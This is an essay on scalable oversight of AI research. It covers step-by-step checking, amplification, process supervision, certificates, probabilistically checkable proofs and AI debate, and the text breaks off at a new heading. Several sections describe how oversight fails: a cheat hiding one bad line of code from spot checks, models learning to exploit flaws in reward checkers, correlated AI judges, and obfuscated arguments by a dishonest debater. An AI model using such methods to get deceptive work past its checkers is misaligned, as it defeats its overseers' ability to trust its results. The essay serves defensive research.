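# Breaking AI Research into Checkable Steps: When Trust in Each Step Can Replace Trust in the Whole Process

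## What it means to trust the steps instead of the process

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write code, run experiments and prove theorems, often faster than people can read the work and sometimes in ways people cannot follow. Since at least 2018, researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, have explored whether people can rely on a result by checking its parts, even when they have no good reason to trust the system that produced it. They propose to split the work into pieces small enough for a person or a program to judge, and to accept the whole if every piece passes and the pieces together establish the result. In the best case, nobody would need to know whether the system was careful or honest, or what goals its training had given it.

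### Three grounds for relying on a result

People who rely on work they did not do usually have at least one of three reasons to trust it: the producer has a good record, the final result passed a test, or someone checked each step that led to it.

The record matters most when readers lack the expertise to judge the work. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes a reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate. The reader can study the claims themselves, or can ask about the authors' reputations and the peer review behind the book. Most people mix the two without noticing. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably could not invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, an employer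 who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug hidden on purpose, so the employer also relies on a judgment about whether the employee would hide one. Someone checking an untrusted system cannot rely on such judgments, so the checks have to be good enough to catch deliberate errors.

When people can test a final result, they don't need to trust whoever or whatever produced it. Andreas Stuhlmueller, of the research nonprofit Ought, gives examples of tasks that people can judge by looking at what happened, such as winning a game of Go, raising a company's revenue and persuading someone to buy a book. Many questions can't be checked this way because the answer comes too late or never comes.

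The third ground applies to these. Ought's 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* illustrates it with the dating of the first stone tools. Archaeologists estimate the age of the sediment layer that holds the tools, using iron-bearing minerals that preserve the state of the Earth's magnetic field at the time. No later event will reveal the true age, but the archaeologists trust the answer because they can give reasons for each part of the inference. Engineers had similar reasons to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, though in that case the final result was eventually tested.

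### A two-point gain in eight steps

Suppose an AI system does a research project and writes a paper claiming that a new training method raises an image classifier's accuracy from 80 to 82 percent on test images excluded from its training. A reader might accept the claim because the system's earlier papers held up. The reader might instead train a classifier with the new method and measure its accuracy on fresh images, or check the original work step by step.

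A *step* is a part of a process that has stated inputs and a stated output, and that someone can judge without redoing the rest. The *checker* is the person, program or model that accepts or rejects a step. A *decomposition* splits a task or an argument into subtasks or subclaims whose answers together settle it. The *combination rule* turns those answers into an answer to the whole.

Steps differ in how much judgement they demand. A *crisp task* has clear criteria of success, on which experts reliably agree. A *fuzzy task* has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote about the distinction in November 2024 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.) Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated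 alignment is harder than you think*, treat the two as ends of a spectrum. They place writing the code for an experiment at the crisp end, and drawing conclusions about what a research paper implies at the fuzzy end. Applied to the two-point gain, the distinction gives roughly this:

| Step | Stated output | What a checker asks | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | "Does the new method beat the usual one?" | Is this the question that readers care about? | Fuzzy |
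| 2. Benchmark | A set of test images and a rival method | Do the images resemble the intended use? Is the rival a fair one? | Fuzzy |
| 3. Code | Programs that train and test both classifiers | Do the programs carry out the methods as described? | Crisp |
| 4. Runs | Logs, with an accuracy for each training run | Did the programs run with the stated settings and produce these figures? | Crisp |
| 5. Choice of runs to report | A list of the runs that enter the paper | Is there a good reason for each omission? | Fuzzy |
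| 6. Statistics | An average gain of two points, with a margin of error | Is the calculation right for data of this type? | Mostly crisp |
| 7. Interpretation | An explanation of why accuracy rose | Does the evidence favour this explanation over its rivals? | Fuzzy |
| 8. Written claim | The sentence in the paper's summary | Do the figures match? Will readers take away more than the work supports? | Figures crisp, wording fuzzy |

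Each row can go to a different checker. Whoever checks the runs needs only the logs and the settings, because someone else has checked the code. The combination rule in this case is that the claim stands if all eight steps pass, since a single bad step may be enough to invalidate it. If the system trained fifty pairs of classifiers and reported only the five with the largest gains, correct code and arithmetic would not make the two-point gain credible.

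The labels in the last column are less firm than they look. Some fuzzy steps become crisper with preparation. If the researchers fix a rule in advance for which runs to report, the checker of step 5 only has to compare the list with the rule, though somebody still has to judge the rule. More worryingly, tasks that appear crisp contain many judgement calls about details, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. Their example is automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another. The searching system has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to interpret and present the results. A reader who commented on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) went further, arguing that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of such calls, so nobody can separate out the fuzzy part of research and check only that. In step 3 above,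 the calls might include how to crop the images or when to stop training, either of which could change the accuracy without counting as a bug.

Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to check. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, although writing down exact criteria is difficult. The harder cases are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where people make systematic errors of judgement. They expect some of these tasks to remain however the work is split, but they think splitting it can still help as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the task it came from. They leave open how often that condition holds for alignment research. It is a reasonable first test of any decomposition, including the table above. If a reader finds step 7 as difficult to judge as the whole paper, steps 1 to 6 have helped little.

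### Amplification and factored cognition

One early form of the idea was a method for training AI systems. Training usually requires a signal that separates good answers from bad ones, but for some tasks neither a program nor a person can supply it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei called such tasks "beyond human scale" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. People may judge the designs poorly, and data on how such systems turn out takes ten years to arrive.

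Their answer was *amplification*. A person receives a question *Q* and writes a subquestion *Q*₁, which a copy of the current AI model answers with *A*₁. After *k* rounds, the person reads the subanswers and writes a final answer *A*. The complete record is (*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ, *A*). For the transit system, the subquestions might cover usefulness, total cost and possible risks, and the cost question splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The developers then train the model to produce the final answers directly. The improved model gives better subanswers, so the person working with it can handle harder questions, and the cycle starts again.

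The scheme works only if a person coordinating several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone. The teamwork need not be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do only slightly better than one. Christiano and colleagues openly state this assumption and support it by analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals, but they leave a convincing demonstration on realistic tasks to future work.

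Unlike checking a finished paper, amplification uses the decomposition only during training. Christiano and colleagues note that the trained model may solve the task in a totally different way from the person who split it up. They count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. But a user of the trained model receives an answer without the steps. A reader commenting on a 2018 talk by Ought asked why anyone should break a question that people can already answer into tiny pieces, only to discard the pieces and train on the top-level answer. The reader did see the point of doing so when the whole task is too difficult for a person. Someone who wants to rely on the two-point gain needs the steps of that particular paper, however its author was trained.

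Ought, which worked closely with Paul Christiano, called the more general idea *factored cognition*. It means solving a hard problem through many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by someone who knows little of the context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. Alone, you would probably fail, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy has 15 minutes of its own time to work, but you get its answer immediately. If each copy can also delegate to 100 more, the second layer alone has up to 10,000 workers, each still limited to 15 minutes. The question is which problems they could solve together.

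Besides being convenient, the short time limit works with isolation to prevent any participant from building up hidden knowledge or a hidden plan over time. In the scheme that Ought presented in its 2018 talk, every subquestion goes to a different person in an isolated workspace, and only questions and answers pass between workspaces. Any bad outcome would therefore have to come from a series of "human-endorsed reasoning steps". Ought considered this far from a guarantee of good behaviour but a better starting point than a system trained only on its results.

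The same isolation creates the main difficulty. A student who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved many easier ones and developed concepts and habits along the way. People who each have 15 minutes must put all of that into written questions and answers, and Ought admitted that it was not clear how. The organisation treated whether thinking can be decomposed as an empirical question and went on to run experiments with people.

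### Ought's case for supervising process

By 2022 Ought had turned the idea into a position on how developers should build AI in general. *Process supervision* means judging or rewarding a system for its individual steps, while *outcome supervision* considers only the final result. Most systems fall somewhere between the two.

One of Ought's two main reasons for supervising process rather than outcomes was that outcomes are difficult or impossible to collect for long-range forecasts, policy and research on AI alignment. People can still judge the steps used to reach an answer. To decide whether iron supplements will help a particular person, for example, a sensible procedure is to clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each study had similar participants and a low risk of bias, discard those that fail, and summarise the rest. People can judge each step without waiting to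 see what happens to the patient.

The other reason is that a system rewarded for a measured outcome may cheat by raising the measurement without achieving what it stands for. An AI researcher rewarded for gains in test accuracy can earn its reward by inventing a better method or by training on the test images. The final accuracy does not show which it did, but checking the code and training data might. Process supervision weakens the incentive to cheat but does not remove it, because a system rewarded for steps that checkers approve can learn to write steps that only look right. Bowkis and colleagues expect that when developers optimise research for human approval, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

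A system can also have parts that are not steps in the sense above. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without being told the rules. Its developers trained its three components together to maximise reward, so even the one that looks like a model of how the game unfolds need not represent the game in a way a person could recognise, and nobody can judge it alone. A similar limit applies inside every step that a neural network performs, because training fits the network's internal parts to whatever makes the whole network perform well. Process supervision therefore covers a step's stated output but not the network's internal workings.

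Ought acknowledged that developers can improve a system on almost any single measure by training it end to end, and that this erodes the separate meaning of its parts. Researchers in computer vision and language processing began with structured systems but abandoned them for end-to-end training, which worked much better. Ought feared that outcome-based systems would be hard to replace once in place, and argued for developing the alternative early.

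*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) classes both amplification and process supervision as *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too large for people to judge directly. It also includes methods in which AI systems argue against each other or judge outputs by written principles. Carlsmith doubts that decomposition works for arbitrarily difficult tasks. A giant team of ordinary online workers, for example, seems badly placed to evaluate a new piece of string theory, however finely the job is divided. He thinks the prospects are better for research at the level of top human experts, because the gap between the checkers' abilities and the work they check is smaller.

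### AI systems as researchers

These arguments were mostly about the future when Ought made them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the work, but the definition doesn't require that person to understand it.

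This weakens the first two grounds for reliance. A new model has a short record, and a successor soon replaces it. We can still check a claim like the two-point gain by testing the final result, but we can't check the most important claims about safety that way. As Bowkis and colleagues observe, nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch whether it does.

Checking each step is hard when there is so much work to check. Leike expected in January 2026 that people would be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher was doing, because alignment research is their own field. Bodkin and colleagues think there will be too much work for humans to oversee long before the work is too difficult for them. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more, and a pseudonymous colleague who sees no real choice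 but to have a second copy of the model read what the first one produced. The second copy is as untested as the first, so people need a reason to rely on its verdicts. That could be its record on errors they already know about, or a way of checking it that takes much less effort than reading the code.

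## When checking every step is enough: results from computer science

Since at least the 1980s, computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem in which a program returns an answer and the user can't tell whether a bug has corrupted it. Some of their solutions are theorems, so they offer the strongest support for trusting steps instead of the system that took them. The theorems hold under exact conditions, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly the guarantee weakens when real checks don't meet them.

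### Why correct steps make a correct computation

A computation passes through a series of states. A *state* is everything that affects what happens next, such as the contents of the computer's memory and the current position in the program. Call the starting state *s*₀ and the later ones *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ. The *transcript* is the complete written record of all of them. Suppose a checker confirms that:

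- *s*₀ is the right starting state for this program and this input;
- each later state follows from the one before it by the program's rules;
- *s*ₙ is a final state and contains the reported answer.

The answer must then be correct, by mathematical induction. The starting state is correct. If a state is the one the program should have reached, and the next state follows from it by the rules, then the next state is correct too. Applying this step *n* times shows that *s*ₙ is correct. The argument holds regardless of who wrote the transcript or why.

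If the items on a bill cost 4, 7 and 9, the running totals are 0, 4, 11 and 20. Someone who wants to report 21 has to write at least one total that doesn't follow from the line above. In *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, Walfish and Blumberg (2015) show that this holds for computations in general. When the claimed output of a computation is wrong, no valid transcript of its steps exists.

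The transcript has to contain the full state. Suppose a training log lists the settings and the accuracy but not the contents of the file of training images. Someone could swap the file halfway through, and every line of the log would still look normal.

The checker has to be reliable, though it needn't be clever, because comparing one state with the next is much simpler than designing the program. And the combination rule has to be sound, meaning that the checks really do imply the conclusion. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, describe a case where this goes wrong in an instructive way. Take a road map and a table that claims to list the length of the shortest route from town S to every other town. A checker can test the table without planning any routes:

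- The distance listed for S is 0.
- No road offers a shortcut. If a road of length *c* leads from U to V, the distance listed for V is at most the distance for U plus *c*.
- Some road accounts for each other town's distance. For every town V there is a road from some town U such that V's distance equals U's distance plus the length of the road.

If every road has a positive length, a short induction proves that any table with these properties is correct. Now suppose that the only road out of S leads to U and is 1 km long, while roads of length zero connect U and V in both directions. The true distance is 1 km for both towns, but a table that lists 0 for both passes every check, because each town's distance is justified only by the other's. Each check was done correctly, but the rule that combined them was wrong for this map. McConnell and colleagues fix this by giving each town a number that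 must rise along any zero-length road used as a justification, which makes circular justifications impossible. Research can contain the same circularity, for example when two papers cite each other for a claim that neither tested.

Even when all of this holds, reading a full transcript takes as much work as running the program again, as Walfish and Blumberg note. Checking it may still be worthwhile if many checkers can share the work, or if the steps were hard to find but are easy to check, as in a mathematical proof. Otherwise the user needs a way to check the result without reading the whole transcript.

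### Certificates

Suppose a program claims that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Finding the two factors takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms them, however the program found them. The factors are a *certificate*, extra output that lets someone check a result without trusting whoever produced it. This certificate proves that 8,051 is not prime, but a user who wants the complete factorisation also has to check that 83 and 97 are prime.

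A certificate can also prove that something does not exist, even when that seems to require an exhaustive search. For example, the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Anyone can confirm that 18 divides both numbers. The certificate that no larger number does is the pair 4 and −5, which an extended version of Euclid's algorithm outputs along with 18. These numbers satisfy 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left side of this equation, so it must also divide 18 and can't be larger than 18.

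McConnell and colleagues call a program that supplies such evidence with every answer a *certifying algorithm*. Two of them, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, came to the idea through a bug. In 1991 they added a program to their software library LEDA that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The method was known to be correct. Two years later a researcher sent them a drawing, with no crossings, of a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw that way. They needed some days to find the mistake in the code.

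They then made the program justify both of its answers. It gives a layout of the network with a "yes", and with a "no" it gives a part of the network that matches one of two small patterns that can't be drawn without a crossing. The user has to understand why the patterns prove the answer, but not how the program found one, or the much harder theorem that every network without a crossing-free layout contains one. By 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory course.

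*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) deals with ordinary programs that supply no certificate. Blum and Kannan's checker makes random choices and can run the suspect program on other inputs. With high probability, it must accept the program's answer if the program is right on every input, and reject the answer if the answer is wrong. It may do either if the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input. McConnell and colleagues object that these requirements also permit very complicated checkers, whose correctness the user has to take on faith. They insist on checkers so simple that a programmer can hardly get them wrong.

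Researchers can go further and prove a simple checker correct. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes such proofs for several LEDA checkers, done with theorem-proving software. At a 2025 seminar on certifying algorithms, Beyer's *Certifying Software Verification* applied the idea to software verification tools, so that these tools also supply evidence for their verdicts.

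Certificates can be used to check programs as well as single answers. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced *proof-carrying code*, in which the owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory outside programs may read. Anyone who wants to run a program there must attach a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. Finding the proof may be slow and need human help, but a small program on the owner's computer checks it quickly. According to *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the owner has to trust only that checker and the policy. Tampering with the program will usually make the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too.

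Necula's main example is a function that adds up the numbers in a list. Nobody can write out a transcript in advance, because the list may have any length. The proof instead uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that one storage location holds a valid list and another holds a whole number. The proof shows that the invariant is true at the first pass and that each pass keeps it true, which is the induction from above applied to all possible runs at once.

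But the policy in this example requires only that the final result be a whole number, so a function that always returned zero would pass. That is acceptable for a policy meant to protect memory, though a certificate covers only the stated property. For the two-point gain, a proof that the training program never reads the test images would rule out one form of cheating, but it would not show whether the comparison with the older method was fair.

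### Small errors over many steps

Most checks are less certain than checking a multiplication. Suppose a person or model misjudges 1% of steps and, in the worst case, every misjudgment lets an error through. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps in a chain are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is less than one in 20,000. To be 95% confident in a chain of 100 steps, we would need an error rate of about one in 2,000 per step. A chain of a million steps, the length of one experiment described later, would need a rate of about one in 20 million.

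These figures give the chance that every step is correct, but some errors don't affect the conclusion. Errors may also cluster, perhaps because a checker was tired, which leaves more chains with no errors. The chance of at least one error is never more than the number of steps multiplied by the error rate. This bound is cruder, but it doesn't assume that errors are independent. If one verdict in 10,000 is wrong, 100 steps will contain an error at most 1% of the time.

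One remedy is to have several checkers vote on each step. If three checkers each have an independent 1% chance of error, the probability that at least two are wrong, making the majority wrong, is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance that all 100 steps hold rises to 97%. If the checkers always make the same mistakes, the extra two do not lower the error rate.

Real checkers fall somewhere between these cases. In a simple model, the three share a single verdict on a tenth of the steps, chosen at random, and judge the rest independently:

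| Checkers | Undetected error per step | Chance that all 100 steps hold |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 37% |
| Three, fully independent | 0.03% | 97% |
| Three, sharing a verdict on a tenth of steps | 0.13% | 88% |
| Three, fully correlated | 1% | 37% |

In the third row, adding more checkers hardly helps. The shared verdicts alone produce an error on 0.1% of steps, so even with unlimited checkers, the chance of a clean chain would be about 90%.

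AI checkers seem to be much more alike than that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ* is worth roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

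All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent errors. The majority verdict was barely more accurate than the best single model, at 72.0% against 71.8%. Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagree, so the panel may well be more accurate on clearer questions, and newer models have replaced several of the nine. But the correlation was similar on two other sets of sentences. Cleverer ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

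This matters when a second copy of a model is asked to read what the first copy wrote, where the correlation is presumably even higher. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI models for research in economic theory, describes a procedure in which one model attacks the claims that another proposes. The paper treats surviving these attacks as evidence but not proof, since the procedure would miss a flawed lemma that both models accept, or an error in a numerical check run only once with a single set of random numbers.

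### Spot checks, and proofs that cannot hide a flaw

Checking every step may take too much work, so suppose that an auditor checks 50 steps out of 1,000, chosen at random, and judges each one correctly. If one step in ten is bad, the auditor will find at least one bad step about 99.5% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.9⁵⁰. If only one step is bad, the auditor will find it 5% of the time, and would have to check 950 steps to raise that to 95%. Walfish and Blumberg likewise criticize spot checks on rented computers because auditing a sample works only if wrong results are fairly common.

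An incompetent researcher would therefore be easier to catch than a careful cheat. The cheat may be able to fake the two-point gain by changing one line of code so that some test images enter the training data.

Ordinary proofs have this weakness too. Sudan (2009), in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, points to the "proofs" that 1 = 2, in which the algebra is correct except for one hidden error, such as a division by zero. In 1992 six computer scientists showed in two papers how to remove this weakness by rewriting any proof so that a reader who looks at only a few places will probably notice if the claim is false. Quanta Magazine (2022) compares this to reformatting a restaurant bill of any length so that a diner can check the total with just a few queries.

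The construction starts by turning the claim into a large puzzle with many yes-or-no values to fill in and many constraints, each involving only three of the values. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the claim has a proof of a given length. A reader can check one constraint at random by looking at its three values. If the claim is false, at least one constraint must fail, but as in the auditor's problem, the reader may be unlikely to pick it. With a million constraints, the chance may be only one in a million.

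The solution is to rewrite the puzzle so that, if the claim is false, every way of filling it in breaks at least a fixed share of the constraints. Polynomials illustrate how rewriting can spread an error. For any list of 1,000 numbers, there is a polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through them. The list can be rewritten as that polynomial's values at a million points, using arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime to keep the numbers manageable. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than 999 points, so changing a single number in the original list changes more than 99.9% of the million values.

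A reader has no correct copy to compare with, and a cheat might write down values that belong to no polynomial. So the early constructions also needed tests, each reading only a few values, to check whether the text is close to a proper encoding and whether the encoded proof follows the rules. Sudan describes a later, simpler approach by Irit Dinur, which transforms the puzzle in repeated rounds. In each round, one operation greatly increases the share of broken constraints but also increases the number of values each entry can take. A second operation brings the number of values back down but also lowers the share somewhat. Together they at least double the share of broken constraints each round, until it reaches a fixed level. Starting from one in a million, this takes at most 20 rounds. Each round lengthens the puzzle by only a constant factor, and a solvable puzzle stays solvable.

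In one version of the result, a reader looks at three bits of the proof and catches a false claim with a probability of almost one half. Repeating the check ten times, which takes 30 bits, reduces the chance of missing a false claim to about one in 1,000, however long the proof is.

One problem is that the rewritten proof can be enormous. Sudan's optimistic estimate for the length of the three-bit version is *n* to the power of a million, where *n* is the length of the original, although other versions are only slightly longer than *n*. Another problem is the work needed to produce the evidence. By 2015 several groups had built working systems on related ideas, some a trillion times faster than the plain theory. Walfish and Blumberg still called them "basically toys", because producing the evidence took several orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself.

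The other catch is more serious for research. The method applies to claims such as "this program, run on this input, produces this output". It could in principle show that the stated code and images gave an accuracy of 82%. But to apply it to the argument that the benchmark was fair, someone would first have to turn "fair" into a formal condition, and people would have to judge that condition in the ordinary way. Some of the same theory lets a checker question the producer over several rounds. This idea also inspired debate between AI systems, which the next section covers.

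### Choosing results by whether they pass

A checker's error rate on a typical sample can give a misleading idea of the results it accepts. Suppose that an AI system makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and 5% of them are correct. The checker passes all 50 correct attempts and only 2% of the 950 wrong ones, which is 19. Of the 69 accepted results, 19 are wrong, or about 28%. If a share *p* of attempts is correct and a share *f* of the wrong ones passes, the share of errors among accepted results is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same checker can look excellent or useless depending on what it receives:

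| Correct attempts in 1,000 | Wrong attempts accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 50 | 19 | 28% |
| 5 | 20 | 80% |

Harder problems belong further down the table, and those are the ones for which people most want help.

Letting the system retry until an answer passes makes it more likely to produce an accepted answer, but that answer is still wrong 28% of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a task's original tests, then used a larger, hidden set of tests to see which ones worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model at the time.

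When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. A task that takes many attempts is usually hard, so a program that finally passes the check is more likely to be wrong. The researchers make an exception for formal proof checkers such as Lean, because these don't accept invalid proofs. If such a checker rejects a valid proof, the system can try again.

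Most of the checkers that developers use on AI output are much worse than the one in the table. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers used to reward models in training. On one set of mathematics problems, a checker that compared final answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If those error rates held for the system that is right 5% of the time, the language model would accept more than seven wrong answers for every right one.

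The rates also depend on which model produced the work. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker with no answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so the accepted results needn't get worse overall, but the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. A checker tested on older models may therefore be much less reliable on newer, stronger ones.

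Training on a checker's verdicts adds another kind of selection, because the model learns to produce whatever passes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the most important factor is whether the model can learn to cause the checker's errors. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% under a perfect checker. Another model, however, collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. In a separate experiment on arithmetic problems, researchers planted a flaw in the checker that the model could learn to exploit, and accuracy fell from 86% to below 1%.

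The calculations for long chains and votes treated errors as accidents that happen at a known rate. The guarantee for probabilistically checkable proofs, however, holds for every false proof, even one written by someone who knows exactly how the checker works. The only randomness is in where the checker looks, and the producer must commit to the proof before learning that choice. A 1% error rate measured on honest work doesn't give the same protection, because a checker who misses one honest mistake in a hundred could miss every deliberate one if the producer knows which kind of mistake to make.

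## Finding the flaw in an argument too long to check

Random spot checks will probably miss a single bad step among thousands, but a second AI system rewarded for finding the error might catch it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two systems against each other for this purpose. Both systems see a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards each system for winning.

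### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In an example from Irving and colleagues, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would branch into hundreds of such points, but the debate follows only one line of argument. If both systems play well, each raises its strongest objection, so an answer that survives would probably have survived the weaker objections too.

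The same approach works for a long calculation. Suppose a program has run for a million steps. One system, the *prover*, reports the final state, and the other, the *critic*, disputes it. The judge knows the starting state and can check any single step, but has no time to check a million. The debate then searches for the error:

1. The prover reports the state after step 500,000.
2. The critic says which half contains the error. If the halfway state is wrong, the first half does. If it is right, the second half does.
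3. The prover reports the state in the middle of the disputed half, the critic chooses again, and so on.

Each round halves the disputed stretch, so about 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one. The judge then decides the debate by checking whether that step follows the program's rules. A prover that has told the truth wins whatever the critic chooses, because every step it might have to defend is correct, while one that lied about the final state loses to a critic that knows the true states. Irving and colleagues note that this version works only for programs with no randomness, since two correct runs of a random process can differ.

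### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues also proved a general result about how much a weak judge can learn from perfect debaters. Their judge is a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one system proposes solutions, the judge can handle problems in the class NP, such as factoring a number, whose solutions are quick to check. If two systems debate, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

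Counting all the primes below a 100-digit number is a problem of this kind. The prover states the total and the count for each half of the range. The critic picks a half with a wrong count, and the prover splits that half again. They repeat this until the range is a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

The judge also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits of a debate that a judge must inspect. For a calculation of *s* elementary operations, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million operations. The prover writes down the result of every operation, and the critic gives the address of one that is wrong, which takes 20 bits in this example. The judge reads the address, the result stored there and the two inputs it came from.

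Probabilistically checkable proofs need only one untrusted prover, but they require precise rules, which nobody can supply for human judgement. Theorists therefore treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the main theorems about checking a single prover are false in general for calculations that consult a black box. Using two competing provers avoids this problem.

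The PSPACE theorem also makes the unrealistic assumption that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and say the value of debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the halving search, the critic can refute a lie because it can run the program itself and see which half is wrong. If it couldn't tell which half was wrong, it couldn't steer the debate towards the error.

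### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Suppose a prover claims that 8,051, the product of 83 and 97, is prime. It argues that the number has no prime factor below 50 and none from 50 to 89. Together these claims would prove that 8,051 is prime, because a number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. A critic tries a few divisions, finds that 83 divides 8,051, and challenges the second claim.

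*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) considers the same argument about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes chosen to be extremely hard to factor. A quick test confirms that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest prover picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The critic knows that the argument is wrong somewhere, but if it could always tell which half to attack, it could factor the number. If the claims cover the range up to the square root, the halving search takes about 1,024 rounds, and a critic that guesses in every round has one chance in 2¹⁰²⁴ of ending at the factor.

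This is an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both sides know has a flaw, though neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could perhaps persuade the judge that factoring is very hard and that failing to find the error therefore means little. But in their experiments with people debating physics problems (described in a later section), dishonest debaters produced obfuscated arguments that didn't so obviously depend on a hard problem.

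In a method Barnes and Christiano describe, the dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports its answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has assumed enough false claims to support almost any answer. Questioning the debater doesn't help, because it needn't know which of its claims are false.

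The judge sees nearly the same thing whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. In both cases, the argument is long and one mistake could ruin its conclusion. One side says a mistake is unlikely, and the other says there must be one but can't point to it. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but almost every step in the obfuscated one is too, so random checks will usually miss the flaw.

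Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments about hard questions, like obfuscated ones, are long and depend on many parts. An obfuscated argument also differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer, but an honest one may too, because an expert who relied on experience and intuition may have to construct a different, much longer argument for a lay judge.

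They concluded that a debate can establish only two kinds of argument: those small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, and those robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be based on either kind. Researchers have since developed protocols for both kinds.

### Writing out the whole argument

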